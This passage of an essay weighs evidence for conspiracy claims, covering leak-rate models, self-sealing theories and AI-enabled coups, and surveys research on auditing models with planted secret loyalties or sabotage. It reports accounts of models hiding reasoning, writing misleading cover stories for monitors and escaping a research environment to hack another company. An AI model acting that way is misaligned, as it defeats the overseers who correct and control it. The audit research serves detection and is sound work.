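Hagen (2022), the most thorough critic, objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes estimated p only from plots that came to light, so the true rate may be lower and silence may be weaker evidence that no plot exists. Grimes admits this is possible but thinks he more than made up for it by overcounting the conspirators, which lowers the estimated leak rate per person. In the NSA case, for example, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000.

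The overcounting has a large effect. If only 300 NSA employees knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a rate of 409 per million, a hundred times higher. Nobody can say whether this effect outweighs the bias from leaving out undiscovered plots.

Hagen also objects that Grimes equates the size of a plot with the size of the institution where it supposedly happened. Organisers can divide up the work so that most people see only a harmless part of it. If scientists at one drug company found a cure for cancer and their managers buried it, not everyone at that company would need to know, let alone everyone at seven others. Hagen guesses that perhaps a few hundred people could have exposed a fake moon landing. A leak is much less likely with so few people, and this objection weakens Grimes's results more than any other.

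However, a critic who counts only the people who knew has to count the same way when estimating p. Ross uses Grimes's method to calculate that a plot of 100 people would have only a 4% chance of leaking in 100 years, and would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance. But Grimes's rate is an average over an entire workforce, most of whom probably knew nothing. At the rate of 409 per million, 100 people who all knew would reach 95% in about 75 years. Small plots are therefore more likely to leak than Ross's figures suggest, though they could still easily stay secret until everyone involved has died.

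Grimes replies that dividing up the work can't protect a scientific fraud, because other scientists test the results for themselves. This is a good answer when outsiders can make the same measurements, as in climate science. A few climate scientists couldn't have invented global warming, since thousands of others would have found different temperatures. The answer is weaker when one organisation holds the evidence. Outsiders can chat with Northlake's model, but they can't repeat its training or read Northlake's internal records.

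### Other objections

There are only three cases, and the highest leak rate is 60 times the lowest. In the same thread as nmrqip, another commenter argued that nobody could get a general rate from them. The journal's editor for the paper replied that three estimates were better than none. Both have a point, because the formula gives a clear answer only for very large and very small groups. The two rates in the table above give a plot of a thousand people either a 4% or an 89% chance of leaking in ten years, so the formula can't settle much about plots of that size.

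Hagen also criticises the Tuskegee figure. Grimes counts from 1947, when penicillin had become available and the doctors withheld it, but they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million. Hagen treats this as proof that the analysis fails, because thousands of people kept a secret for four decades. But he also thinks the figure of 6,700 people is far too high, and one long-lived secret doesn't show that most secrets would last. The lower rate only moves the 95% mark for the moon landing from 3.7 years to about 4.6.

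Ross doubts that leaks are independent. Someone who has kept quiet for twenty years will probably stay quiet, and a boss can threaten a whole team at once. Both make a leak less likely than the formula suggests. For example, if 100 people each have a 1% chance of talking and decide separately, there is a 63% chance that at least one will talk. If they all do whatever their boss does, the chance is 1%.

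Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but people often ignore leaks. According to Hagen, the telephone technician Mark Klein described the NSA's access to AT&T's data in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden. None of them had Snowden's documents, and little happened. Ignored leaks affect Grimes's estimates less than they seem to, because he measured the time until each scandal broke. His rate therefore already describes leaks that people believed. Still, a sceptic who says that nobody has talked needs to look for people who talked and were ignored, as well as famous whistleblowers.

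Finally, a plot can succeed even if it comes out later, a point Hagen takes from Coady. This matters a great deal for coups, because a leak after the new rulers had taken control might make no difference. If 5,000 people had to keep a coup secret for six months, the chance of a leak would be 1% at Grimes's lowest rate and 30% at the FBI rate, compared with 18% and 99.9% over ten years.

Hagen still accepts that, all else being equal, a larger plot is more likely to be exposed than a smaller one. The objections undermine the idea that anyone can name a number of people above which a plot is impossible, but they mostly don't challenge the comparison between larger and smaller plots.

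### When AI replaces the accomplices

The likelihood that someone involved would talk has usually been a fairly strong reason to doubt claims of a plot against a modern state. Davidson and colleagues say that building a serious military force today takes many people a long time, which makes secrecy virtually impossible. They expect AI to change this. If AI systems and robots could design and manufacture weapons, a company or an official could assemble a force without workers who might report it. AI might also replace soldiers, officials and engineers, who are potential whistleblowers too.

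Suppose that 200 Northlake employees would have to know about a secret loyalty because they write the training code, prepare the data and check the results. At the FBI rate, the formula gives a 21% chance that at least one of them leaks it within five years. If AI does the work of all but three, the chance falls to 0.4%, and if the chief executive can manage alone, no employee has to know about the loyalty.

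In the AXRP interview, Davidson discusses the justifications that leaders have to give their helpers. These justifications can also alert everyone else, because a leader can't easily spread an ideology among thousands of officials without the opposition hearing about it. A leader with obedient AI systems wouldn't need to spread an ideology.

Even without AI, the number of people who take part in a coup is a poor guide to how many know about it in advance. Davidson describes plotters who call the senior officers together, announce that everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Most soldiers go along with whichever side they expect to win, so a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest believe the outcome is settled. He thinks a coup could likewise succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional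 crisis.

The argument from numbers is weaker at a company where people do or check less of the work. If ten engineers read every change to the training code, a plotter has to deceive or recruit all ten, however capable the company's AI is. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people review all the code, and that separate human teams control different stages of development even after AI could run the whole process. One benefit of these rules is that they keep up the number of people a plotter would have to deceive or recruit.

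AI systems could also report a plot themselves. Davidson and colleagues want developers to configure them to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. A company might run a million copies of a model, but these would be an extreme case of Ross's problem with independence, because anyone who trained the model to keep quiet would silence every copy at once. The copies would help most if the plotter hadn't managed to retrain them, since even a small chance of each one raising the alarm would add up over a million conversations.

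### The traces that remain

Even a plot with few people requires actions, many of which leave records. Most of the records in the table below come from safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them.

| Trace | What it could reveal | Why it might not |
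|---|---|---|
| Logs of who used which model and for what | An executive asking a model to tamper with its successor | Executives may demand access without monitoring |
| Records of computing power | A training run that nobody has accounted for | A plotter could hide the tampering inside an approved run |
| Training data, code and the history of changes | Material that teaches the model to favour one person, and who added it | Companies may not let auditors see it |
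| Fingerprints of the weights | Any change made after training | A loyalty added during training is already in the fingerprint |
| Purchases of chips, robots and factory equipment | Preparations for building a private force | The same equipment has ordinary uses |

Some of these traces involve people outside the plot. A company that secretly built thousands of armed drones would need land, electricity and parts, and its suppliers would have invoices even if they didn't know what the parts were for. Davidson and colleagues think governments should pay attention to what a factory could produce, not just what its owner says it is for, because a plant that makes delivery drones might be able to switch quickly to weapons.

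Records can expose a secret only if somebody reads them, whereas a worried engineer can go to a reporter unprompted. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts how activists exposed COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against political groups in the United States, by breaking into an FBI office and giving the stolen files to the press. Auditors need a legal way to get the equivalent files from an AI company.

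Auditors also need to trust the records they get. An executive who can order a secret loyalty may also be able to order changes to the logs, so Davidson and colleagues suggest storing a model's fingerprint in several safe places as soon as its training ends. An AI that auditors use to search the records could be disloyal too, especially if it came from the company they are auditing. They would do better to use a rival developer's AI and to compare the company's logs with records the company doesn't control, such as its electricity bills and its chip suppliers' invoices.

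## Theories that explain away missing evidence

Suppose auditors search Northlake's training records and find nothing. The columnist can accept that this counts against her theory, or she can reply that the chief executive cleaned up the records before the auditors arrived. Her reply might be true, but if she has a reply like this for every result, no search could show that she is wrong. A theory is self-sealing when its supporters count missing or contrary evidence as further proof of the plot.

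### Good and bad rescues

Defending a theory against a fact that seems to contradict it is sometimes reasonable. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where to look, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it.

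Le Verrier was right once and wrong once, but both times he told astronomers what to look for. If the columnist explains the missing evidence only by saying that the plotters are clever, she gives the auditors nothing to look for. Noordhof calls this kind of explanation counterevidence neutralisation.

The fault therefore lies more in how someone defends a theory than in the theory itself. Napolitano, who defines conspiracy theories as self-sealing beliefs, accepts that one person can hold a theory in this way while another holds the same theory and stays open to evidence. So readers can't tell whether the Northlake accusation is self-sealing until they see how the columnist responds to the audit.

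### The growing circle of suspects

*Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) uses the example of a theory about the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. According to this theory, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) was watching the bombers and planned to arrest them at the last moment. The theory claims that the ATF bungled the operation and then hid its failure by making Timothy McVeigh, who had played only a small part, look like the ringleader.

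Such theories rely on what Keeley calls errant data, which are facts that the official account either leaves unexplained or seems to contradict. In the Oklahoma City bombing, for example, early reports said that the ATF had been warned, and McVeigh drove away in a car without licence plates, which seems too stupid for a ringleader. A conspiracy theory explains these oddities as well as the bombing, so it appears to explain more than the official account. But Keeley points out that some of the information about any event is wrong, so even the best theory shouldn't fit all of it.

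His main objection is that believers have to distrust more and more people. At first, only a few ATF agents and their superiors need to be lying. Then the FBI and other agencies investigate and report no ATF plot, so the believer has to add them to the plot. Reporters must have come across the evidence too, and since they haven't published it, the believer has to distrust them as well. The theory should become less believable with each addition.

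Keeley thinks this eventually undermines everything else the believer knows. Most people who believe gold is an element have never tested it. They rely on scientists who check each other's work, just as they rely on competing reporters and official investigators to learn about public events. His extreme example is Holocaust denial. He quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson's observation that a conspiracy able to deceive people about six million deaths could deceive them about anything, including whether the Second World War took place.

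Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theory starts with a probability of 10% and three organisations investigate it separately. Each has an 80% chance of exposing the plot if there is one. The chance that all three fail to expose a real plot is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so three reports of "no plot" lower the theory's probability from 10% to about 0.09%. The 0.8% already includes the possibility that the plotters corrupted all three investigations, so a believer doesn't raise the probability by insisting that they did. The believer would have a better reply if one minister controlled all three organisations, because they would then count as roughly one investigation and the probability would fall only to about 2%.

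This argument is much weaker against small plots. As 1000-Word Philosophy notes, only theories about plots with pervasive influence on public institutions require such widespread distrust. The columnist accuses four people at one company, and their silence is almost no evidence either way. She can suspect them and still trust the FBI, the newspapers and established science. The argument starts to apply to her when outsiders investigate. If she adds the auditors to the plot, then the regulator who appointed them and then the reporters who read the audit, her theory comes to require widespread distrust too.

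### Real plotters do hide things

Keeley does not think a conspiracy theory is unwarranted just because nobody can decisively refute it. Physicists find neutrinos hard to detect, but people investigating a plot are looking for plotters who try to avoid detection. Richard Nixon obstructed the investigation of Watergate. Oliver North did the same in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the money to arm Nicaraguan rebels. If investigators had given up the first time the evidence went against them, they might never have uncovered either plot.

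Keeley lists five typical features of unwarranted conspiracy theories, including that they contradict the official account and rely on errant data, meaning facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that conflict with it. He admits that Watergate and Iran-Contra have all five. He concludes that no list of criteria can separate warranted theories from unwarranted ones in advance, and that people have to watch how a theory fares over time.

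A suspicion of a cover-up is also much more reasonable when there is some sign of one besides the failure to find a plot. One of the doctors who performed President Kennedy's autopsy burned the first draft of his notes. That is a fair reason to trust the surviving version less, although it doesn't show who shot Kennedy. The columnist would have a stronger case if a technician had seen somebody deleting files the night before the audit.

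Keeley goes too far when he writes that, because plotters hide things, missing evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" a conspiracy theory. Plotters' secrecy can explain why evidence is missing, but that doesn't make the missing evidence a reason to believe in the plot.

### What silence can show

Suppose there is a 2% chance that Northlake's chatbot has a secret loyalty, and auditors are about to search the training records. To keep the sums simple, assume that they never find a trace of a loyalty that doesn't exist. A search that finds nothing then has these effects:

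| If there is a loyalty, the plotters are | Chance that auditors find a trace of it | Likelihood ratio of an empty search | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Careful | 10% | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| Perfect at hiding | 0% | 1 | 2% |

The better the plotters are at hiding, the less a search that finds nothing counts against the claim. But even if they hide perfectly, the ratio only reaches 1, so the probability stays at 2%.

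This follows from a general rule. Write H for the claim and E for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The probability of H today is the average of the two probabilities it could have after the search, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result would raise it, the other must lower it. If the plotters are careful, there is a 0.2% chance that the auditors find a trace, which would make H certain, and a 99.8% chance that they find nothing, which would lower its probability to 1.8%. The weighted average is still 2%, the same as today's probability.

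Missing records can sometimes be evidence of a plot. If honest companies nearly always keep logs of their training runs, and Northlake's logs for March are missing, that gap is more likely if there was a plot than if there wasn't. But then complete, ordinary logs would have been evidence against a plot. If the columnist calls missing logs proof of a plot and would have called complete logs proof of a skilful forgery, she is wrongly counting both outcomes as evidence for a plot.

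### Checklists of warning signs

Some psychologists think that the way people argue for a theory gives away whether it is likely to be true. In *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (2020), Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook list seven traits of conspiratorial thinking, whose initials spell CONSPIR:

- **Contradictory:** believing ideas that can't both be true, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death
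- **Overriding suspicion:** distrusting the official account so completely that nothing could support it
- **Nefarious intent:** assuming that the plotters' motives are always bad
- **Something must be wrong:** remaining sure that the official account is a deception even after giving up a specific accusation
- **Persecuted victim:** seeing oneself as both the victim of the plotters and the hero who stands up to them
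- **Immune to evidence:** treating evidence against the theory as the plotters' work
- **Re-interpreting randomness:** believing that nothing happens by accident.

Lewandowsky argues on an LSE blog that thinking like this is a poor way to find the truth. He would dismiss a theory if all the evidence for it came from such thinking, but take it seriously if ordinary methods such as investigative journalism or whistleblowing had turned up evidence, as they did for Iran-Contra. The word "all" matters because a whistleblower with an authentic document may also be suspicious, angry and convinced that nothing happens by chance.

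Readers also have to recognise the traits, which is difficult. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to test whether computers could do it, using 41 articles from an existing collection of conspiracy texts and 18 newer ones from a website known for spreading conspiracy theories. Two trained annotators marked the passages that showed a trait, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements, which produced 1,974 short extracts. The team merged "overriding suspicion" with "something must be wrong" because they could rarely tell the two apart in a text. The annotators hardly agreed at all on which passages were contradictory.

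Bates and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100, with marks lost both for missing a trait and for seeing one that wasn't there.

| | Finding every trait | Finding the main trait |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest trait | 14 | 17 |
| Best language model | 43 | 61 |
| Human annotators | 62 | 70 |

The models dated from 2024, so today's would probably do better, but even the people were far from perfect. More importantly, the scores don't show how well the traits work as a test of truth, because every extract came from a conspiracy article and showed at least one trait. To calculate a likelihood ratio for a trait, we would also need to know how often a person or a model would see it in a sober article about a real plot.

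Tangherlini and colleagues (2020) compared a real conspiracy, Bridgegate, with an imaginary one, Pizzagate. In Bridgegate, allies of New Jersey's governor closed lanes leading to a busy bridge in 2013 to punish a local mayor. Pizzagate was the theory that leading Democrats were abusing children at a pizza restaurant in Washington. The researchers used software to extract the people, places and organisations from news reports about Bridgegate and online posts about Pizzagate, and to map the connections between them. The Bridgegate network stayed within New Jersey politics, while the Pizzagate network relied on believers' interpretations of leaked emails to connect areas of life that otherwise had little to do with each other.

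It makes sense to ask what connects the parts of a story and whether those connections depend on one doubtful source. But this comparison covers only one pair of cases, and some of the difference may come from comparing professional reporters with people posting online. Real plots can also link people and events that seem unrelated. A theory that linked Iranian missile purchases to rebels in Nicaragua would have looked much like Pizzagate's network until investigators confirmed it.

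### The checklist on two warnings

Here are two invented warnings. The first comes from a former Northlake engineer: "The training logs for March are missing. I asked about them twice, and my manager moved me to another team. I think somebody changed the chatbot to favour the chief executive. The company's audit doesn't reassure me, because he picked the auditors. If an outside team recovers the logs and they look normal, I'll accept that I was wrong."

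The second is an anonymous post: "One secret council runs every AI company. It controls all the newspapers, and they've been exposing it for years. Those silly mistakes chatbots make are coded messages. Every safety test that finds nothing proves how deep this goes. They've tried to silence me, but I won't stop until you're all free."

| Trait | The engineer | The anonymous post |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | No | Yes, about the newspapers |
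| Overriding suspicion | Perhaps, since she distrusts the audit | Yes |
| Nefarious intent | Yes | Yes |
| Something must be wrong | No, she has a specific suspicion | Yes |
| Persecuted victim | Yes, she thinks the company punished her | Yes |
| Immune to evidence | At first sight, since she rejects the audit | Yes |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Perhaps, since logs do get lost by accident | Yes |

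The checklist flags the post, but a hurried reader could also tick five of the seven boxes for the engineer. She assumes a bad motive because she is reporting what she takes to be misconduct. She feels persecuted because her manager moved her, possibly as a punishment. She rejects the audit for a reason that anyone can check. She could still be mistaken, but the ticks don't help determine whether she is.

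A baseless claim can also pass the checklist. Suppose the post were reworded: "It seems probable that a single body coordinates the leading AI companies. Its members may well have good intentions, and the question deserves further study." This version has none of the seven traits, but there is still no evidence for it. A forecast that is measured in tone, like *AI-Enabled Coups*, would pass too, but that doesn't make it right.

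Immunity to evidence is the only trait that bears directly on whether a claim can be tested. A reader who sees it should check whether the claimant rejects all contrary evidence or only evidence from a source with a known problem. The engineer rejects one audit but names another she would accept.

### A loyalty that looks normal

Secret loyalties are the hardest case, because a competent plotter would make the chatbot behave normally for nearly everyone. If an ordinary conversation looks the same with or without a loyalty, it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Whether anyone could refute the columnist therefore depends on what else auditors can examine. Researchers have studied this by deliberately planting goals and biases in models and asking auditors to find them.

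The auditors do well when the model hasn't been trained to hide what it does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work. Working with an automated auditor, he classified all five correctly within two hours. He was over 97% confident about each saboteur, and gave each of the two harmless models less than a 50% chance of being one. The automated auditor's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded damning examples from the other two, but they got lost among thousands of transcripts. The researchers hadn't trained any of the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result shows little about whether an audit would find a secret loyalty.

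Planted behaviour is harder to identify in models that don't disclose it when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model many times and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%, but the average across tools was 22.2% on the hardest type of model.

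These figures overstate how well a real audit would do. Every model had something to find, and an auditor who gave a regulator ten different accusations, at most one of them true, wouldn't be much help. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted this narrowly may be easier to find than problems that arise more diffusely.

Even a model's confession may be weak evidence that it has a fault. One tool in AuditBench was supposed to make models more honest, but it often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had more success with an add-on that trains a model to describe what it has learned. An investigator using it succeeded on 59% of attempts on AuditBench's 56 models, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. But when they used it on a model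 with 52 planted habits that all served one goal, the model reported 16 of them and never mentioned the goal.

Shenoy and colleagues also measured false alarms. They applied the add-on to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These models reported something like this in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for other models without this habit. One such report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a probability of 2% to about 4%. Further reports from the same model wouldn't each double the odds, because a model that gives one false report is likely to give more.

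*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside questioning failed to expose secret loyalties in Qwen-2.5, but occasionally worked once the auditors knew whom the model favoured. Checks of the training data also flagged planted examples.

Auditors who can retrain a copy of a model can also test for a behaviour they suspect by training the copy on blatant examples of it, while letting only a small part of the model change. A model that already has the behaviour hidden tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report that this worked on five pairs of models that ten kinds of trick questions had failed to tell apart, and on seven of the AuditBench behaviours. It also worked on a habit nobody had planted, a public model's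 tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't.

The auditor has to guess roughly what behaviour to look for but doesn't need to know what triggers it. This suits the Northlake case, since the columnist has already named the person who is supposed to benefit. But the seven behaviours didn't include the preference for Russia, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

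Outsiders can also watch for political bias that a company adds by changing a chatbot's standing instructions, as happened with Grok. Kröger and Barkett (*Don't Change My View*, 2025) asked a model the same questions before and after a possible change and tested whether the answers differed by more than chance. Their method was correct about 95–100% of the time. It needs answers from before the change, so it would miss a bias present from the start. Even a typing error in the instructions could trigger it, so somebody would still have to work out whether the change was political.

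So the claim about Northlake can be tested, but some tests are far better than others. Suppose auditors had a 22% chance of finding a real loyalty by questioning the chatbot, and never raised a false alarm. If they found nothing, the probability would fall from 2% to about 1.6%. Using similar tools again might add little, because when one fails on a model, the others often fail too. On the hardest AuditBench models, no tool beat plain chatting by more than about two percentage points. The auditors would learn more from a different kind of test, such as checking the training data or retraining a copy.

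The columnist could fall back on claiming that the chatbot has a hidden loyalty that leaves no trace in the data, escapes every inspection and will be acted on only once, on the day of a coup. Nobody can rule that out today. But every test result would then be equally likely with or without such a loyalty, in Northlake's chatbot or any other, so she would have no more reason to suspect Northlake than she had before the first test. A regulator who doesn't believe the columnist might still reasonably conclude that no company should put a chatbot in charge of weapons until better tests exist.

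### What finding would lower your confidence?

This is the question to put to anyone who makes such a claim. A useful answer names something a person could look for, and is given before anyone looks. The columnist might say, "I'm at 40%. If independent auditors get the full training data and find nothing that favours him, I'll go down to 10%." Readers can then argue about whether 10% is low enough, and hold her to what she said.

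"Nothing" is an honest answer, but it means she isn't basing her confidence on evidence. "I'd believe it if he proved his innocence" is hardly better, because nobody could say what that proof would look like. She could also demand a test that will never happen, such as a search of every computer the company has ever owned. If she names findings in advance but replaces each one with a new one when it turns up, her answers no longer mean anything.

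Northlake should have to answer the same question about its confidence that the chatbot is clean. If its engineers call every answer that favours the chief executive a random glitch and dismiss every critic as a rival's paid agent, its denial is self-sealing too. It could instead promise to stop selling the chatbot and open the training records if the chatbot recommends the chief executive's businesses over similar ones in 70 of 100 paired questions.

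## Weighing insiders and people with something to gain

Until Northlake opens its training records, outsiders have to rely on people who have seen them. The same is largely true of real AI companies. Even METR's published assessment of Anthropic had much of the best evidence redacted. The public therefore hears about the strongest models from employees, executives, rivals, investors and officials, nearly all of whom stand to gain or lose from what they say.

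### Questions to ask about a witness

The former Northlake engineer in the earlier example said that the March training logs were missing and that her manager moved her to another team when she asked about them. Suppose a Northlake salesman also tells a friend, "They wiped the logs."

The most useful question is how each of them knows. The engineer looked for the logs herself and found them gone, but she didn't see anyone delete them, so she knows only part of what she suspects. The salesman heard the story third-hand, and by then "missing" had become "wiped". If each person passes a story on accurately 80% of the time, a story passed on by three people has only a 51% chance of arriving intact.

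It also matters whether the insider gives her name. Anyone can question a named witness, and she loses her reputation if she turns out to have lied. Fewer people will speak under their own names, but liars are especially reluctant to. If 3% of insiders would put their names to the allegation against Northlake when it was true and 0.3% when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be 10, compared with 3 for the anonymous allegation. An anonymous source whose identity a reporter has checked is also very different from a post that nobody can trace, because readers can look up the record of the reporter they are relying on.

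A witness who gives something up to speak is probably sincere. If the engineer gave up valuable Northlake shares to talk, she most likely believes what she says, but she could still be wrong. She may also stand to gain in ways nobody can see, such as from a job offer from a rival.

The ten reposts of the insider's allegation added no evidence for it, and colleagues who have all read the same internal messages add little to each other's accounts.

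Documents help because they predate the argument and other people can examine them. But a leaker can choose one alarming email from a thread of forty, so it is worth asking for the rest.

### What the law lets insiders disclose

An insider may stay anonymous because the law protects reports to officials much better than it protects interviews. From 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires AI companies to protect whistleblowers, as The Decoder reported. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to reporters. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of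 a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors and former staff, if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the EU laws it covers. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Insiders can report to their company or go straight to an authority. They can go public if the authority doesn't act in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger, among other cases.

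Neither law fits the Northlake engineer's situation well. A chatbot that steers people toward the chief executive's businesses probably wouldn't kill anyone, and it may not break any rule she could name. California also has a general law protecting employees who report suspected violations to the authorities, but she would again need a violation to report. So if she talks to a reporter and asks for anonymity, readers can infer little about her honesty from that.

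### Two dozen unnamed sources

In November 2026, Mills reported for the news site Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills cites "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the companies.

The claim that some employees hold this view is well supported, since people can reliably report their own opinions. Whether "many" hold it is harder to judge. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, two dozen would be about a quarter of one percent, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter about safety.

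The sources also said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Only someone who ran those tests or read the results could know this. Mills says some of the sources had direct knowledge of the implications of releasing the models, which is vaguer than having seen the tests. This part of the story could come from ten testers, or from one tester and nine colleagues who had heard about her results.

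Public evidence gives it some support. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and described its new controls. A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing accident, so I would give this incident more weight than any of the anonymous quotations. The incident proves that containment has failed, but not that the newest models are beyond anyone's control.

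Some insiders have also spoken on the record. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But he was quoting an essay by his chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he was taking little risk and wasn't offering an independent view.

Other employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. This is a prediction about other people's motives, not a report of something the employees witnessed. Those who have watched their bosses make similar decisions can predict better than outsiders.

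The companies' replies slightly support the claim that employees are worried. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Neither reply, as Mills quotes it, disputes the claim. A company that knew a story was false would probably say so, as Anthropic had done about a different story in August.

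A day later, Amodei did object to a different Axios story, about whether people should hand control to AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said he opposed handing governance to AI and had mixed views about automating particular tasks. His complaint was about how Axios had described his opinions, so it has little bearing on what two dozen other people told a reporter.

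One option under discussion at both companies is to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. Nobody in the report on unreleased models alleges a plot, but this option would give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warned about, even if everyone involved only wanted to keep the public safe.

### "The only private company in the world"

Much weaker testimony caused a bigger quarrel in August 2026. On the *All-In* podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said he had been told "by multiple people I trust" that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". According to Kahn, Baker took this as evidence of a vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI.

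Baker gave his own name, but he didn't hear the remark and didn't identify anyone who did. He gave no date, occasion or recording. His several trusted sources may all have got the story from one dinner guest, and the remark may have been a joke. Even an accurate quotation would show only that Amodei predicted his company might outlast all others, not that he was planning it.

Two Anthropic employees immediately denied the story. Sholto Douglas called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*, and the company's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". These denials are also weak evidence, because both people work for Amodei and neither can have heard everything he has said in private.

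The week of argument gives a reader little reason to change their mind. Suppose they start with a 10% probability that Amodei made the remark, and that the story had a 50% chance of reaching Baker if it was true and a 20% chance if it was false, because people make up stories about famous executives. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the probability to 22%. If Anthropic's staff would deny a false story 95% of the time and a true one 70% of the time, their denials have a ratio of 0.74 and lower the probability to 17%.

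Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but added that "multiple very serious people in Silicon Valley" had heard some version of the story and believed it. He thought they found it believable because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. That fit is a reason to start with a higher probability that the story is true, but people believing it for that reason adds no evidence beyond Amodei's public statements.

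Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, pointed out that Amodei's long answer didn't directly address the quotation. Amodei's silence on that point is slightly suspicious, although plenty of people don't respond to gossip. He did address the forecast, and according to Kahn, he said that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, but that this is very different from saying that only one company or a few will exist.

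In the first of his two posts, Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or distributed widely. He argued that fair institutions can themselves spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He thought AI tends to concentrate power because of its scaling laws, the pattern that models improve as developers put more resources into them. In his view, openly released models help somewhat but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes his view that the right rules could "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies", presumably including his own.

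These public statements are far more useful than the rumour because people can read them and argue about them. The same goes for the dispute about free will in November. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI are ‘absurd’* (2026) reports Amodei's denial alongside his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", and in February 2026 he said that in some safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Neither remark contradicts his denial, since the first is a prediction and the second is about particular tasks, but critics who find them worrying can quote them directly.

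### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people think the warnings about AI are themselves a plot. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. Sacks was claiming that Anthropic uses fear to bring about strict rules that it can easily follow and smaller competitors can't. That year he also used the label "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the network of people and organisations that warn of disaster.

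Anthropic's lobbying is well documented. The Decoder reported that it was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly. It also has a lot of money at stake, since its annual revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion by August 2026. Sacks infers that the warnings are a tactic for protecting that money.

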